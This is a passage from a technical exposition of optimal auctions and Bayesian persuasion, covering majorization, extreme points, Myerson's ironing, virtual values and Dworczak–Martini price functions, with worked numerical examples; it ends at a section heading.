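A similar counting argument limits a signal. Take the share 1 − t of buyers with the highest expected values. On average, their expected values equal their true values, since a posterior mean is the average true value of the people who receive a message. No group of that size can have higher true values in total than the buyers who truly rank above t. Hence

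∫ₜ¹ W(s) ds ≤ ∫ₜ¹ V(s) ds for every t,

with equality at t = 0 because posterior means average to the prior mean. In other words, V majorizes W, and the distribution of expected values is a *mean-preserving contraction* of the prior, meaning that it has the same mean and is no more dispersed.

Applying this condition to a V that is 0 up to rank 0.7 (the innocent) and 1 above it (the guilty) gives the earlier limit of 0.6 on the prosecutor's conviction rate.

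The converse holds here too, so every contraction of the prior comes from some signal. The result goes back to David Blackwell's work on comparing experiments in the early 1950s and to Strassen (1965), in *The Existence of Probability Measures with Given Marginals*. Leskelä and Vihola (2017), in *Conditional convex orders and measurable martingale couplings*, state Strassen's theorem in a form that is close to a signal. If the distribution of x is a contraction of the distribution of y, one can draw x and y together so that the average of y given x is x. This becomes a signal when y is the true value and x is the message, drawn from its conditional distribution given y. A buyer who receives the message x then has an expected value of x.

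The theorem also has a version for weak majorization, in which the average of y given x is at least x. This version suits a seller with a stock of goods, who can offer an expected quality of x by creating a lottery whose average quality is at least x and discarding the excess. An information designer can't do the same, because she can't lower everyone's expected value at once.

### Why the direction reverses for distribution functions

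Much of the persuasion literature works with distribution functions, where F(x) is the share of true values at or below x and G(x) is the share of posterior means at or below x. The feasibility condition is then reversed, so G must majorize F, and the two versions are easy to confuse.

The simplest check uses a uniform prior and a signal that reveals nothing. F and V are then the same straight line from 0 to 1. W is flat at 1/2, while G jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 1/2. The areas to the right of 1/2 are:

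| | Full information | No information |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile function | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| Distribution function | 0.375 | 0.5 |

A quantile function plots value against rank, and swapping the axes gives the distribution function. Pulling values towards their mean makes the quantile function flatter and the distribution function steeper. Among increasing functions with the same integral, steeper ones tend to majorize flatter ones.

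Gushchin and Borzykh (2017), in *Integrated quantile functions*, derive the reversal from a formula. Let J(x) be the area under the distribution function from 0 to x and K(u) the area under the quantile function from 0 to u, for values that are never negative. Then

K(u) = max over x of [xu − J(x)].

J enters K with a minus sign, so a distribution with a smaller J everywhere has a larger K everywhere. With a uniform prior, J(½) and K(½) are both 1/8 if the signal reveals everything, while J(½) falls to 0 and K(½) rises to 1/4 if it reveals nothing. *A Rothschild-Stiglitz Approach to Bayesian Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) uses J to describe what a signal can achieve. For a uniform prior, the feasible J are all the convex curves between x²/2 (full information) and a curve that stays at 0 until x = 1/2 and then rises with slope 1 (no information).

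Kleiner, Moldovanu and Strack (2021), in *Extreme Points and Majorization*, call the set of increasing functions that f majorizes MPS(f), for "mean-preserving spreads". The name fits if f is a distribution function, but if f is a quantile function, the members of MPS(f) describe less dispersed values. A designer who is unsure which way her majorization condition should run can test it on the signal that reveals nothing, which is always feasible. If the condition excludes that signal, it is the wrong way round.

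Distribution functions remain useful for persuasion because a sender's average payoff is linear in them. If her payoff is v(x) when the posterior mean is x, her average payoff is ∫ v(x) dG(x), which is linear in G but usually not in W. A seller's revenue from competing bidders is linear in W rather than G, so the form a designer should use depends on the objective.

### One function with two readings

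Suppose two bidders have uniform values, and consider the function that equals t for t below 1/2 and 3/4 for t above 1/2.

As an allocation rule, it describes an auction in which the higher bidder wins unless both bidders are in the top half, in which case a coin toss decides. A bidder in the top half wins whenever his rival is in the bottom half, which has probability 1/2, and wins half the time otherwise, so his total chance of winning is 3/4. A bidder at a rank t below 1/2 wins with probability t, as under the efficient rule.

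As a quantile function of expected values, it represents a signal from which buyers in the bottom half learn their exact value and the rest learn only that they are in the top half. Values in the top half are uniform between 1/2 and 1, so their expected value is 3/4.

Replacing 3/4 with 0.8 raises the area to the right of 1/2 to 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, which exceeds Border's limit of (1 − ¼)/2 = 0.375. The seller would have to find a winner in the top half 80% of the time, but at least one bidder is there only 75% of the time. The signal is also impossible, because people whose values average 0.75 can't all expect 0.8.

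Replacing 3/4 by 0.7 leaves the auction feasible, with the seller keeping the good in some cases where both bidders are in the top half. But it makes the signal infeasible, because the total area falls from 0.5 to 0.475 and expected values no longer average to the prior mean.

The two readings also have opposite effects on revenue. If the bidders know their values and the efficient rule applies, the revenue formula gives 1/6 per bidder, or 1/3 in all. Using the function as the allocation rule lowers the total to 7/24, about 0.29, because bidders in the top half no longer pay to get ahead of one another. Using it as the signal, with the efficient rule in place, raises the total to 17/48, about 0.35. If the winner pays the loser's bid, two bidders in the top half both bid 3/4, so the price is 3/4 rather than the lower of their true values, which averages 2/3.

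### The extreme points

A designer still has infinitely many increasing functions to choose from, but she can ignore most of them. An *extreme point* of a set is a member that is not an average of two other members, like the corner of a polygon. Kleiner and colleagues found all the extreme points of the two kinds of set that arise here.

Each extreme point of the set of functions that a given f majorizes equals f outside some collection of disjoint intervals, and on each interval it is constant at f's average there. The function in the two-bidder example has this form, with a single interval from 1/2 to 1. Under weak majorization, an extreme point can also be zero below some cutoff, with any intervals lying above it. Other functions are not extreme because, wherever a function is rising and the area condition holds with slack, one can bend it slightly in either of two opposite directions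 without leaving the set. The function is then the average of its two bent versions.

For the functions that majorize f, an extreme point again equals f outside a set of intervals, but on each interval it takes at most three values, which are f's values at the two ends and one value in between. The theorem assumes that f is continuous and that the functions stay within f's range. If f is the prior distribution function, the corresponding signal either reveals the states in an interval or pools them into one or two posterior means.

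Kleiner and colleagues illustrate both cases with f(s) = s² and the interval from 1/4 to 3/4. As a distribution function, f puts half of all states in that interval. In the first set, the extreme point moves these states out to the two ends, with about 21% of all states going to 1/4 and 29% to 3/4. In the second set, the extreme point in their example moves them inwards, with about 19% going to 13/32 and 31% to 5/8. Both moves preserve the mean.

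A linear objective has an optimum at an extreme point. Every function in these sets is a mixture of extreme points, possibly infinitely many, by a theorem of Gustave Choquet. The value of a linear objective at a mixture is the average of its values at the extreme points being mixed, so at least one of them does at least as well as the mixture.

Selling to a single buyer is the simplest example. The limiting function is 1 everywhere, so the extreme points are 0 up to a cutoff and 1 above it, which are exactly the posted prices (or never selling). If the seller instead gives a buyer with a uniform value the good with probability equal to his rank, this is equivalent to drawing a price at random between 0 and 1. It earns 1/6, the average over those prices, while the best single price earns 1/4. Every other procedure also earns an average over posted prices, so no form of haggling or lottery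 can earn more than the best posted price.

Mixtures can also be used to prove the other half of Border's theorem, that every rule meeting Border's condition can be carried out by an auction. A later survey, also titled *Extreme Points and Majorization* (Kleiner, Moldovanu and Strack, 2026), first shows how to run an auction for each extreme point. The seller excludes bidders below the cutoff, gives everyone in the same interval the same score, awards the good to the highest score and breaks ties at random. Any other rule that meets the condition is a mixture of extreme points, so the seller can carry it out by choosing one of these auctions at random.

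In each of these auctions, a higher report never lowers a bidder's chance of winning, whatever the others report, so suitable payments make honesty best for him even if he knows their reports. Every symmetric mechanism in which honesty is best only on average over the others' reports therefore has an equivalent that meets this stricter requirement and gives each type the same expected surplus. This means a seller with symmetric bidders loses nothing by imposing the stricter requirement.

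Every extreme point in the first set is needed, because each is the only optimum for some linear objective. Extra constraints create further extreme points. Augias and Uhe (2025), in *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals*, find the extreme points when majorization bounds a function from both sides, as when a sender must reveal at least a minimum amount of information.

The same signal can have a distribution function G that is an extreme point and a quantile function W that is not. With a uniform prior, suppose a sender uses one message for states between 0.05 and 0.55 and another for all the rest. The posterior means are 0.3 and 0.7, each with probability 1/2. G is an extreme point because no other distribution on those two numbers has a mean of 1/2. W is not an extreme point because it is a mixture, with weight 0.8 on the function that equals 0.25 below rank 1/2 and 0.75 above it,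 and weight 0.2 on the constant 0.5. A seller whose revenue is linear in W therefore never needs such a signal and can just reveal values or pool whole intervals of them. A sender whose payoff is linear in G may do strictly better with two messages that overlap in this way.

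## Finding the best selling mechanism: revenue curves and ironing

A seller who posts the price V(t) earns an average revenue of

r(t) = V(t)(1 − t).

This function is the *revenue curve*. If buyers know their values, so that W = V, the revenue formula for an increasing allocation rule X becomes

revenue = ∫₀¹ r(t) dX(t) + X(0) r(0).

Revenue is therefore a weighted sum of heights on the curve, where the weights are the increases in X and add up to at most 1. A seller facing one buyer puts all the weight on the highest point, which corresponds to the best posted price. A seller facing several bidders can't do this, because under Border's condition she cannot promise the good to everyone above that rank. Myerson's method finds the best rule in that case.

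### The procedure

Suppose N bidders have independent values from the same distribution, and let Q(t) = tᴺ⁻¹ be a bidder's chance of winning when the highest value always wins. The seller proceeds as follows:

1. Plot r(t) against rank.
2. Find the rank t\* at which the curve peaks. The value at that rank, V(t\*), is the *reserve price*, and bidders below it never win.
3. Draw the curve's *concave envelope*, the smallest concave function that lies on or above it. It looks like a string pulled tight over the top of the curve.
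4. Above t\*, give bidders the chance Q(t) wherever the curve touches the envelope. Wherever the curve lies below the envelope, pool the whole stretch of types by giving them all the average of Q over that stretch.
5. Compute the payments from the envelope formula.

Replacing the curve by its envelope is called *ironing*. Myerson does the same thing with the curve flipped, taking the highest convex function that lies on or below r(0) − r(t).

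### Virtual values and marginal revenue

Suppose the seller cuts her price just enough to reach the buyers at rank t. She gains V(t) from each of them, but everyone ranked above them now pays less too. Her net gain per extra buyer is the *virtual value*:

φ(t) = V(t) − (1 − t)V′(t) = −r′(t)

The minus sign appears because selling to more people means moving left along the curve. For a value v with distribution function F and density f, the same quantity is v − (1 − F(v))/f(v). If values are uniform between 0 and 1, this is 2v − 1, so serving a buyer with value 0.7 adds 0.4 to revenue and serving one with value 0.3 subtracts 0.4.

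Bulow and Roberts (1989), in *The Simple Economics of Optimal Auctions*, pointed out that φ is a monopolist's marginal revenue, the change in total revenue from selling one more unit. A plot of value against the share of buyers who have at least that value is a demand curve, and the textbook calculation of marginal revenue from this curve gives φ. Bergemann and colleagues credit the connection to a 1996 paper by Bulow and Paul Klemperer, but it was already the main point of the 1989 paper.

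Bulow and Roberts restate Myerson's auction in these terms. The seller converts each reported value into a marginal revenue and gives the good to the bidder with the highest marginal revenue, if it is positive. The winner pays the lowest value he could have reported and still won. They also show that the expected revenue of any auction equals the winner's expected marginal revenue, counted as zero when the seller keeps the good, as long as bidders with the lowest possible value gain nothing. When two bidders have uniform values and the higher one wins, the winner's value averages 2/3, so expected revenue is 2 × 2/3 − 1 = 1/3, as before.

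The method also covers bidders who differ in ways the seller can see, since each then has his own revenue curve. In Bulow and Roberts's example, A's value is uniform between 0 and 10 and B's is uniform between 10 and 30. In an ordinary rising auction, B always wins and pays 5 on average. A minimum bid of 15 excludes A and raises average revenue to 11.25. The optimal auction compares the bidders' virtual values, which are 2v − 10 for A and 2v − 30 for B. If A's value is 8 and B's is 17, their virtual values are 6 and 4, so A wins despite his lower value. He pays 7, the value at which he would have tied. This auction earns about 12.08 on average. Myerson explains that handicapping the stronger bidder discourages him from understating a high value.

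### Regular distributions and the reserve price

A distribution is *regular* if the virtual value rises with the value or, equivalently, if the revenue curve is concave. The curve is then its own concave envelope, so the seller doesn't need to iron it and only has to find its peak. She can also choose the winner separately for each set of reports without checking the truth-telling constraints, because a higher value means a higher virtual value and so never lowers a bidder's chance of winning. Uniform, normal and exponential distributions are all regular (Hartline 2013, *Optimal Mechanisms*).

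If the bidders are also symmetric, the optimal auction is a second-price auction with a reserve price. The highest bidder wins if his bid meets the reserve, and he pays the larger of the reserve and the second-highest bid. For two bidders with uniform values, the reserve is 1/2. A quarter of the time both values are below it, and the seller earns nothing. Half the time only one is above it, and she earns 1/2. In the remaining quarter she earns the lower value, which then averages 2/3. Her expected revenue is 5/12, compared with 1/3 without a reserve.

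The reserve equals the best posted price for a single buyer, however many bidders there are. Hartline explains that the reserve doesn't affect the price when two or more bidders are above it, and that when only one is, the seller is in effect dealing with a single buyer. More bidders do make a sale more likely. With uniform values, the seller keeps the good with probability 1/2 when there is one bidder and 1/32 when there are five.

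### A dip below the reserve price

Regularity is sufficient but not necessary for a second-price auction with a reserve to be optimal. Bergemann and colleagues use the example V(t) = t⁴, in which most values are close to zero. The revenue curve is t⁴ − t⁵, and the virtual value is t³(5t − 4), which falls until rank 3/5 and then rises.

The envelope starts as a straight line from the origin and joins the curve where the line becomes a tangent. This requires r(t)/t = r′(t), or

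t³ − t⁴ = 4t³ − 5t⁴,

which gives t = 3/4. The flat stretch of ironed virtual values therefore extends beyond the ranks where the virtual value is falling. Flattening only the part up to 3/5 would not be enough, because the virtual value there is −0.216, while its average over all lower ranks is −0.086.

The curve peaks at t = 4/5, so the reserve price is (4/5)⁴, or about 0.41. Everyone on the ironed stretch ranks below 4/5 and is excluded by the reserve, so the best auction is again a second-price auction with a reserve. With five bidders it earns about 0.324, compared with 0.278 without the reserve.

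### An auction where ironing matters

Now suppose there are two bidders, and each has a value of 10, 4 or 3 with probability 0.2, 0.2 or 0.6. The revenue curve is a sawtooth that jumps up at ranks 0.6 and 0.8, where the value steps up, and falls in between. Only the peaks matter, because they correspond to selling to everyone willing to pay a given price. Virtual values come from the slopes between neighbouring peaks. For example, cutting the price from 10 to 4 lowers revenue from 2 to 1.6 and raises the share of buyers served by 0.2, so the virtual value of a buyer with value 4 is −0.4/0.2 = −2.

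| Value | Probability | Revenue from one buyer at this price | Virtual value | Ironed virtual value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 | 3 | 7/3 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.6 | −2 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 2 | 10 | 10 |

The envelope runs straight from a height of 3 at rank 0 to a height of 2 at rank 0.8, passing over the tip at 0.6. Its slope gives both lower values an ironed virtual value of 1.25. The envelope peaks at rank 0, so the seller excludes no one. A bidder with a value of 10 beats any bidder with a lower value. If neither bidder has a value of 10, the seller tosses a coin, because she treats values of 4 and 3 alike.

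At least one bidder has a value of 10 with probability 0.36, so revenue is 10 × 0.36 + 1.25 × 0.64 = 4.4. If the bidder with the highest value always won, the winner's value would be 4 with probability 0.28 and 3 with probability 0.36, and revenue would be 10 × 0.36 − 2 × 0.28 + 7/3 × 0.36 = 3.88.

We can check both figures by computing the interim payments, which are what a bidder pays on average given his own value. As in the two-value example, the lowest type gets no surplus, and each higher type gets just enough surplus to stop him from reporting the next lower value.

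| Value | Highest value wins: chance of winning | Highest value wins: payment | 3 and 4 alike: chance of winning | 3 and 4 alike: payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 0.9 | 6.2 |

Weighting the payments by 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 gives expected revenue of 1.94 per bidder if the highest value wins and 2.2 if the seller pools the lower values. Pooling lowers the payment from each bidder with value 4 by 1.3. But it lets the seller charge 1.7 more to each bidder with value 10, who now gains less by posing as a bidder with value 4 because he would win the good 40% of the time instead of 70%.

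To collect these payments, the seller tosses a coin when the bids tie and charges the winner 3 if both bidders are low and 10 if both are high. A high bidder facing a low one wins and pays 6.5. She can't charge him more, because by posing as a low bidder he would have an even chance of getting the good for 3, an expected gain of 3.5. Bulow and Roberts point out that the lottery among pooled bidders need not be fair. For example, the seller could always favour the bidder whose name comes first in the alphabet.

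### Why no auction can beat the envelope

Write r̄ for the envelope and φ̄ = −r̄′ for the ironed virtual value. Since X is increasing, none of the weights in the revenue formula is negative, so raising the curve from r to r̄ cannot lower the total. Integration by parts then gives

revenue ≤ ∫₀¹ φ̄(t) X(t) dt.

The envelope is concave, so φ̄ increases with rank. The seller therefore maximizes the integral by shifting chances of winning towards the top ranks as far as Border's condition allows and giving no chance to ranks where φ̄ is negative. This means no rule can earn more per bidder than the integral of φ̄(t)Q(t) from t\* to 1.

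The pooling rule reaches this limit. Raising the curve to r̄ does not change the rule's revenue, because X is flat wherever the original curve and r̄ differ and so puts no weight there. Replacing Q by its average on a pooled stretch loses no revenue either, because φ̄ is constant there.

The same argument can be put in terms of linear programming. Every linear programme has a *dual*, a minimisation problem in which each candidate solution gives an upper limit on the original's value. Kleiner and colleagues show that when the seller cannot withhold the good, the candidates in the dual are the concave functions on or above r, and the quantity to minimise is the candidate's average height, weighted by the increases in Q. The envelope is the lowest candidate at every rank, so it is the solution, and the seller can construct it directly. If she can withhold the good, the candidates must also never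 rise with rank, and the solution is flat at the peak's height up to t\* and follows the envelope after that.

In the three-value example, Q(t) = t, so the limit is the area under the envelope. The area is 2 up to rank 0.8 and 0.2 beyond it, for a total of 2.2 per bidder, or 4.4 for both. The auction that pools the two lower values earns exactly 4.4, so it is optimal.

Kleiner and colleagues say that no procedure like ironing is known for persuasion problems written in terms of distribution functions. The dual of such a problem requires a convex function above a given curve, and there is generally no lowest such function.

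### What ironing is worth

The height of the envelope at rank t is the most the seller can earn from one buyer if she must sell with probability exactly 1 − t. Where the envelope lies above the curve, she earns that amount by mixing two prices. Bulow and Roberts give the example of a monopolist with 20 units whose q-th most eager buyer values a unit at 100 − 2q, or at 70 − q/2 beyond the twentieth. A price of 60 sells all 20 units for 1,200. She earns 1,250 if she instead charges 65 for a guaranteed unit, which 15 buyers accept, and lets the next 15 enter a draw for the remaining five, where winners pay 55 each. The fifteenth buyer values a unit at 70 and expects to gain 5 whether he buys a guaranteed unit or enters the draw.

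Bulow and Roberts trace the technique to a numerical example by Harold Hotelling in 1931 and credit Michael Mussa and Sherwin Rosen with first developing it fully, in a 1978 paper on product quality.

*The Cost of Simple Pricing* (Schlom, 2025) calculates how much a seller can lose by avoiding such lotteries. If she can serve at most a share c of buyers, the best mechanism earns at most 2 − c times as much as the best single price, and for some distributions of buyers' values the ratio comes arbitrarily close to this bound. Suppose she can serve half of them, and one buyer in a thousand values the good at 500 while the rest value it at 1. A price of 1 and a price of 500 each bring in 0.5 per buyer. She can earn almost 0.75 per buyer by offering a choice between a guaranteed unit for about 251 and a roughly even chance of getting a unit, with buyers paying 1 only if they get it.

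For one good and two bidders, Schlom's bounds imply that the optimal auction can earn at least 1.5 times as much as the best second-price auction with a reserve, but never more than twice as much. In the three-value example, it earns only 22% more than the best such auction, which has a reserve of 10 and earns 3.6.

### Mistakes to avoid

Ranking bidders by their un-ironed virtual values can give them a reason to lie. In the three-value example, the seller would favour a value of 10, then a value of 3, and never sell to a bidder with value 4. A bidder would then win half the time with a value of 3 and never with a value of 4, so X would not be increasing, and no payments could make honesty optimal. With payments from the envelope formula, a bidder with value 10 would gain 0.5 by reporting honestly and 3.5 by reporting 3. The seller's revenue calculated from the virtual values is 5, but if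 everyone reported 3, she would collect only 3.

Another mistake is to iron a curve of revenue plotted against price instead of rank. Hartline explains that ranks are uniformly distributed, so one can average virtual values over a range of ranks without reweighting them. Equal ranges of values can contain very different numbers of people.

Suppose values follow an exponential distribution with mean 1. The virtual value is v − 1, which rises with v, so the distribution is regular and needs no ironing. But revenue as a function of price is p·e⁻ᵖ, which peaks at p = 1 and then falls towards zero. A concave function that starts to fall eventually drops below zero, so the concave envelope of this curve must stay flat beyond p = 1. A seller who ironed with this envelope would treat all bidders with values above the reserve price of 1 alike. With two bidders, she would earn about 0.60, compared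 with 0.67 from a second-price auction with the same reserve.

Even when a seller pools the right types, she can average their virtual values incorrectly. The simple average of −2 and 7/3 is 1/6, but the correct average, which weights each virtual value by the number of bidders of that type, is 1.25. The error can matter if she values the good herself, because Myerson's rule is to sell only if the winner's ironed virtual value is at least her own value. If she valued the good at 1 and used the simple average, she would wrongly keep it whenever neither bidder had a value of 10.

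### When bidders' values are related

The procedure also assumes that bidders' values are independent of one another. Myerson gives an example in which two bidders each value the good at 10 or 100, and both have the same value two-thirds of the time. A seller who applied the procedure to each bidder separately would charge 100, which excludes bidders with a value of 10, and earn 66⅔ on average.

She can do better by selling to a bidder who reports the highest value, charging him that value, and adding a side bet. Anyone who reports 10 must pay 30 if the other bidder reports 100 and receives 15 if the other reports 10. A bidder whose value is 10 expects to break even on the bet, because the other's value is 10 with probability 2/3. A bidder whose value is 100 faces the reverse odds, so he expects to lose 15 on the bet if he reports 10. This loss cancels his expected gain from the chance to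 buy at 10. The seller earns 70 on average, which is the expected higher value, and the bidders' expected gain is zero.

Myerson notes that this auction has another equilibrium, in which both bidders always report 10. He also notes that the auction sometimes requires the seller to pay the bidders. If she can't pay them, the most she can earn is again 66⅔.

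## Finding the best disclosure rule: concavification and price functions

A seller irons by drawing the concave envelope of her revenue curve. A sender can also find her best payoff from a concave envelope, but she has to draw it over the receiver's beliefs, which is impractical with more than a few states. If her payoff depends only on the posterior mean, she can instead guess a signal and use prices to check whether any other signal would do better.

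### The envelope over beliefs

Kamenica and Gentzkow's method combines two facts. The receiver's posterior belief determines what he does, so the sender can write her expected payoff as a function of that belief alone. She can also produce any collection of posterior beliefs that averages to the prior. To do this, she sends message s in state ω with probability

(posterior probability of ω after s) × (overall probability of s) ÷ (prior probability of ω).

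Suppose a product is equally likely to be good or bad. The sender wants the receiver's probability that it is good to be 0.6 three-quarters of the time and 0.2 otherwise. These beliefs average to the prior of 0.5, so some signal produces them. She sends the favourable message with probability 0.6 × 0.75 ÷ 0.5 = 0.9 if the product is good and 0.4 × 0.75 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6 if it is bad.

With two states, a belief is a single number, and the sender can plot her payoff against it. If a signal splits the prior into two beliefs, her average payoff is the height, at the prior, of the line joining the corresponding points on the curve. The highest average payoff she can reach this way is the height of the curve's concave envelope at the prior. For the prosecutor, the curve is 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 from there on, so the envelope rises in a line from 0 at belief 0 to 1 at belief 0.5, and its height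 at the prior of 0.3 is 0.6. Aumann and Maschler called this construction *concavification*.

The sender gains from persuasion exactly when the envelope lies above the curve at the prior. It is optimal for her to reveal nothing if the curve is concave and everything if it is convex.

The method also works for some costly signals. *Costly Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2013) assumes that a signal's cost is proportional to how much it reduces uncertainty on average, measured for example by entropy. The sender adjusts her payoff at each belief for the cost and takes the envelope of the adjusted curve. At one level of cost, the prosecutor's best investigation leaves the judge's belief in guilt at either 0.15 or 0.5, and the conviction rate falls from 60% to 43%. She no longer seeks conclusive proof of innocence. If investigating costs five times as much, she doesn't investigate.

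### Too many states to draw

With three states, the payoff is a surface over a triangle of beliefs. With four or more, nobody can draw it, and a computer search soon becomes infeasible as the number of states grows. If a computer rounds every probability to a whole percentage, it has 101 beliefs to consider for two states and about 4.3 trillion for ten. If the state can take any value between 0 and 1, the space of beliefs has infinitely many dimensions.

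Kamenica and Gentzkow prove some results that don't require a graph. Suppose the receiver has finitely many actions and strictly prefers one of them at the prior. The sender then gains from persuasion if, at some belief, she would rather have him act on that belief than on the prior. If her best signal ever leads him to take the action she likes least, he must be certain when he takes it that it is right for him. These results help rule out bad signals, but they don't usually identify the best one.

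### When only the posterior mean matters

The problem is much smaller if the sender's payoff depends only on the posterior mean. Kolotilin, Li and Zapechelnyuk (2024), in *On Monotone Persuasion*, discuss a government that wants public support. Each citizen supports it if its expected quality is at least his own threshold, and all citizens follow the same news. Suppose that quality is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and that the share of citizens whose threshold is at or below m is

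v(m) = 3m² − 2m³.

The government's payoff at a posterior mean of m is then v(m). Thresholds near 1/2 are the most common, so the curve is S-shaped, convex up to 1/2 and concave above it. If citizens learn the exact quality, average support is the area under the curve, which is 1/2. If they learn nothing, support is v(1/2), which is also 1/2.

Concavifying v itself gives a value that the government cannot reach when quality is uniformly distributed. A straight line from the origin touches the curve at m = 3/4, where v is 0.84375, and its height at the prior mean is 0.5625. To reach that value, the government would need a posterior mean of 0 a third of the time and 3/4 the rest of the time. But a message can have a posterior mean of 0 only if it is sent only when quality is exactly 0, which happens with probability zero under a uniform distribution. The split would be possible if quality were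 either 0 or 1, with equal probability. The government could then send the favourable message whenever quality was 1 and a third of the time when it was 0.

Kamenica and Gentzkow explain that the envelope over means gives only an upper limit on the sender's payoff. Still, she can gain exactly when the envelope lies above v at the prior mean. Here the envelope is 0.5625 and v is 0.5 at that point, so some signal must beat both full disclosure and silence.

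### Revealing, pooling and sending two messages

The distribution of posterior means must be a mean-preserving contraction of the prior. The sender therefore needs to consider only the extreme points of this set, which Kleiner and colleagues identified. The corresponding signals divide the states into intervals and, within each interval, either reveal the state, pool all states into one message, or use two messages. *Optimal persuasion via bi-pooling* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2023) calls these signals *bi-pooling* policies.

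Revealing states tends to raise the average payoff where the payoff function is convex, because it spreads out the posterior means, while pooling tends to raise it where the function is concave. With an S-shaped payoff and a continuous prior, the best signal is *upper censorship*, which reveals each state below a cutoff and pools all those above it. Kolotilin, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2022) found a condition on the payoff that is necessary and sufficient for upper censorship to be optimal under every prior.

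If the prior is continuous, the sender can need two messages for one interval only when the payoff has an M-shaped stretch (concave, then convex, then concave). For example, suppose the state is uniform and her payoff is

−1,000 (m − 0.3)² (m − 0.7)².

This is 0 at posterior means of 0.3 and 0.7 and negative everywhere else. Revealing nothing gives her −1.6. If she reveals only whether the state is above or below 1/2, the means are 0.25 and 0.75, and she gets about −0.51. She can get 0 with the two messages described earlier, one for states between 0.05 and 0.55 and the other for all other states.

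That signal pools the worst states with the best, which may be unacceptable in practice. As Kolotilin and colleagues point out, a bank regulator may be unable to give weaker banks higher scores. The sender can avoid this by randomising: she sends the "0.3" message with probability 5/6 when the state is below 0.6, and the "0.7" message otherwise. Higher states are then at least as likely as lower ones to get the better message. But a regulator may also be unable to randomise credibly. Without randomisation or misordered scores, the sender's best option in this example is the simple cutoff at 1/2.

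### Why ironing fails

Ironing works because the pointwise minimum of two concave functions is concave, so one of the concave functions above the revenue curve is lowest at every point. The persuasion dual instead seeks, among convex functions above the payoff, the one with the smallest average under the prior. The pointwise minimum of two convex functions is usually not convex, so in general no candidate is lowest at every point.

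In the government's problem, for instance, a convex function that is never below v can touch it at m = 5/8 or at m = 1, but not at both. If it touched v at both, it would lie on or below the straight line joining those two points, but v is above that line between them.

Lowering the function in one place therefore means raising it in another, and the prior determines which trade-off is best. If quality is equally likely to be 0 or 1, only the function's heights at those two points matter, and the best choice is the line from the origin that touches v at 3/4. With a uniform prior, that line's average height is 0.5625, and a different convex function has a lower average. A seller can construct her envelope from the payoff alone, but the sender can't construct this function that way, so she starts from a guess about the signal.

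### Checking a guess with prices

*The Simple Economics of Optimal Persuasion* (Dworczak and Martini, 2019) treats persuasion as a small market economy. The sender is a consumer who starts with the prior distribution and spends it on posterior beliefs, each of which has a price. A single firm can turn the prior into posterior beliefs by garbling the state. The posterior beliefs the sender has guessed are optimal if there are prices at which she buys them and the market clears.

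In practice, she looks for a *price function* p(m) that meets four conditions:

1. The price is at least the payoff, p(m) ≥ v(m), at every m.
2. The price function is convex.
3. The price equals the payoff at every posterior mean that her signal produces.
4. The average price of the posterior means equals the average price of the states under the prior.

The last condition holds if p is a straight line across each group of states that share a message.

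The first two conditions don't involve the signal, and together they limit the average payoff from any signal. The first implies that a signal's average payoff is at most the average price of its posterior means. The second implies that the average price of the posterior means is at most the average price of the states, because a convex function's average cannot fall when each posterior mean is spread back out into the states behind it. So no signal can have an average payoff above the average price of the states. The third and fourth conditions turn both inequalities into equalities for the guessed signal, so its average payoff equals that limit.

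### The government's best policy

Because v is S-shaped, the government should try upper censorship with some cutoff c. The states above c average m\* = (1 + c)/2.

Suppose it raises the cutoff slightly, so that citizens now learn the exact quality when it is just above c. It gains support of v(c) in those states. It loses the v(m\*) that they brought in as part of the pool, but the pool's average rises without them. The net loss is v(m\*) + v′(m\*)(c − m\*), which is the height at c of the tangent to the curve at m\*. The gain minus the loss works out as

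(m\* − c)² (3 − 4m\* − 2c).

At the best cutoff this is zero, so 4m\* + 2c = 3. Substituting m\* = (1 + c)/2 gives c = 1/4 and m\* = 5/8.

A quarter of the time, quality is below 1/4 and citizens learn it exactly. These states contribute 7/512 to average support. The rest of the time, citizens know only that quality is above 1/4, and v(5/8) = 175/256 of them, or about 68%, support the government. Average support is

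7/512 + ¾ × 175/256 = 539/1,024 ≈ 0.526.

This is 2.6 percentage points more than under full disclosure or silence, but the calculation has compared only different cutoffs. To rule out every other signal, the government needs a price function. Condition 3 requires p to equal v up to 1/4 and to touch it at 5/8. A function that stays above a smooth curve and touches it has the same slope there, so p must follow the tangent at 5/8 across the pooled states:

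p(m) = v(m) for m up to 1/4

p(m) = 45m/32 − 25/128 for m above 1/4

| m | Payoff v(m) | Price p(m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 0.156 | 0.156 |
| 1/2 | 0.500 | 0.508 |
| 5/8 | 0.684 | 0.684 |
| 3/4 | 0.844 | 0.859 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.211 |

The four conditions all hold:

1. Above 1/4, p(m) − v(m) = 2(m − 5/8)²(m − 1/4), which is never negative. Below 1/4, the two are equal.
2. The curve v is convex up to 1/4, where its slope is 1.125. The straight line then starts from the same height with a steeper slope of about 1.406, so p is convex throughout.
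3. The signal produces posterior means between 0 and 1/4 and a mean of 5/8, and p equals v at all of these.
4. The pooled states all lie on the straight part of p, so their average price is the price of their mean. The average price of all the states is therefore 539/1,024, the same as average support.

No signal of any kind can raise average support above 0.526.

The price of a state is the government's gain per unit of probability added to that state. State 1, the highest-quality state, has a price of 1.21. This exceeds the maximum support of 1 because adding probability to state 1 also raises the average quality of the pool, which increases support in all the other pooled states.

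Kolotilin and colleagues describe how a government could carry out such a policy by censoring the media. Suppose each news outlet has its own standard and endorses the government if quality meets it. The government allows only the outlets with standards up to 1/4. Citizens can then work out any quality below 1/4 from which outlets endorse the government. If all the permitted outlets endorse it, citizens learn only that quality is above 1/4. With a finite number of outlets, the best policy is still to allow all the sufficiently supportive ones and ban the rest. In a polarised society, where citizens' thresholds form two clusters, the government either bans every outlet or allows a single moderate one.

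### How a wrong guess shows

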